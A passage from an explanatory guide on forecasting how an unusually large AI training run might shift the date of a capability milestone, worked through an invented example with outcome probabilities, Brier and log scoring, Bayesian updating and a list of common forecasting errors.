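1. The milestone, with the test, the success rate and the budget.
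2. The run, with its expected size and release date.
3. The baseline, which is the date expected if the run had only the trend's compute.
4. A list of outcomes that don't overlap, with probabilities that add up to 100%.

All the details in this example are invented. In January 2027, a forecaster considers a model that a developer plans to release that November, after a pretraining run with five times the compute the trend predicts. The milestone is an AI system that completes half of a fixed set of year-long software projects for a tenth of what people would charge. The baseline forecast for reaching this milestone is December 2029.

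Nobody will observe when the milestone would have arrived without the larger run, so the forecaster also needs a measure she can check sooner. She chooses the ECI and, at the baseline rate of 16 points a year, expects a score of 190. A model that scores 8 points higher is six months ahead of the baseline.

| Outcome | ECI score | Probability | Change in date | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
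| Delay | 182 or less | 10% | 6 months later | −0.6 months |
| No change | 183–197 | 60% | None | 0 |
| Moderate gain | 198–213 | 25% | 6 months sooner | +1.5 months |
| Large gain | 214 or more | 5% | 18 months sooner | +0.9 months |

The mean gain is only 1.8 months, counting each gain or delay at the minimum for its row. Yet there is a 30% chance that the milestone comes at least six months sooner, and the unlikely large gain contributes half of the mean.

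The tail can matter even more for planning. If the harm from being unprepared grows with the square of the months lost, the large gain would account for 64% of the expected harm from an early arrival, even though it is only one-fifth as likely as the moderate one. A government that needs a year to prepare should focus more on the 5% chance of a large gain than on the mean.

### Scoring and revising it

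In *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, Kokotajlo and his co-authors argue that concrete predictions let people judge years later who was right. The Brier score is a common way to do this. For each outcome, the scorer takes the probability the forecaster gave it and subtracts 1 if it happened or 0 if it didn't, then squares the result and adds up the squares:

*Brier score = Σ (probability − result)²*

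A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. If the example model gets 192 on the ECI, the outcome is "no change" and the forecast scores 0.10² + 0.40² + 0.25² + 0.05² = 0.235. If the model gets 200, the forecast scores 0.935. Giving every outcome 25% always scores 0.75, so the forecast is better than that in the first case and worse in the second.

One result is weak evidence of skill, because a good forecaster will often see an outcome she thought unlikely. She should make similar forecasts for many runs and compare average scores. If her probabilities in the example are right, her score will average 0.565, while someone who is always certain of "no change" will average 0.8.

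The Brier score penalizes forecasters too little for underestimating the probability of rare events. If a large gain happens, a forecaster who gave it 5% scores 1.335, and one who gave it 0.1% and moved the difference to "no change" does only slightly worse, at 1.49. The logarithmic score, −ln(probability of what happened), separates them more clearly, at 3.0 and 6.9.

The forecaster should also revise her probabilities as news arrives. Suppose the developer publishes an unusually low loss before release. She judges that there was a 10% chance of such a low loss if a delay was coming, 20% if there would be no change, 50% for a moderate gain and 80% for a large one. She multiplies each original probability by the matching figure and divides by the total:

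| Outcome | Before | Before × chance of the news | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10% | 0.010 | 3% |
| No change | 60% | 0.120 | 41% |
| Moderate gain | 25% | 0.125 | 42% |
| Large gain | 5% | 0.040 | 14% |

The mean gain rises from 1.8 to 4.8 months. If the model then scores 200, it is 10 points, or 7.5 months, ahead, which moves the baseline to about May 2029. That revision assumes a one-time jump in abilities required for the milestone.

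Several errors are common in forecasts of this kind:

- Forecasters count a gain twice, for example by adding a bonus for faster chips to a compute total that already includes them.
- They leave out delays, although a large run can fail or take chips away from experiments.
- They choose the milestone after seeing the results, which makes any new ability look like a successful prediction.
- They treat developers as independent. If three developers each have a 5% chance of a large gain, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14% if their chances are unrelated, but only about 5% if all three depend on the same discovery.
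- They rely on company leaders, whose changes of mind about scaling are the reason *Is AI progress slowing down?* gives for not trusting their forecasts.
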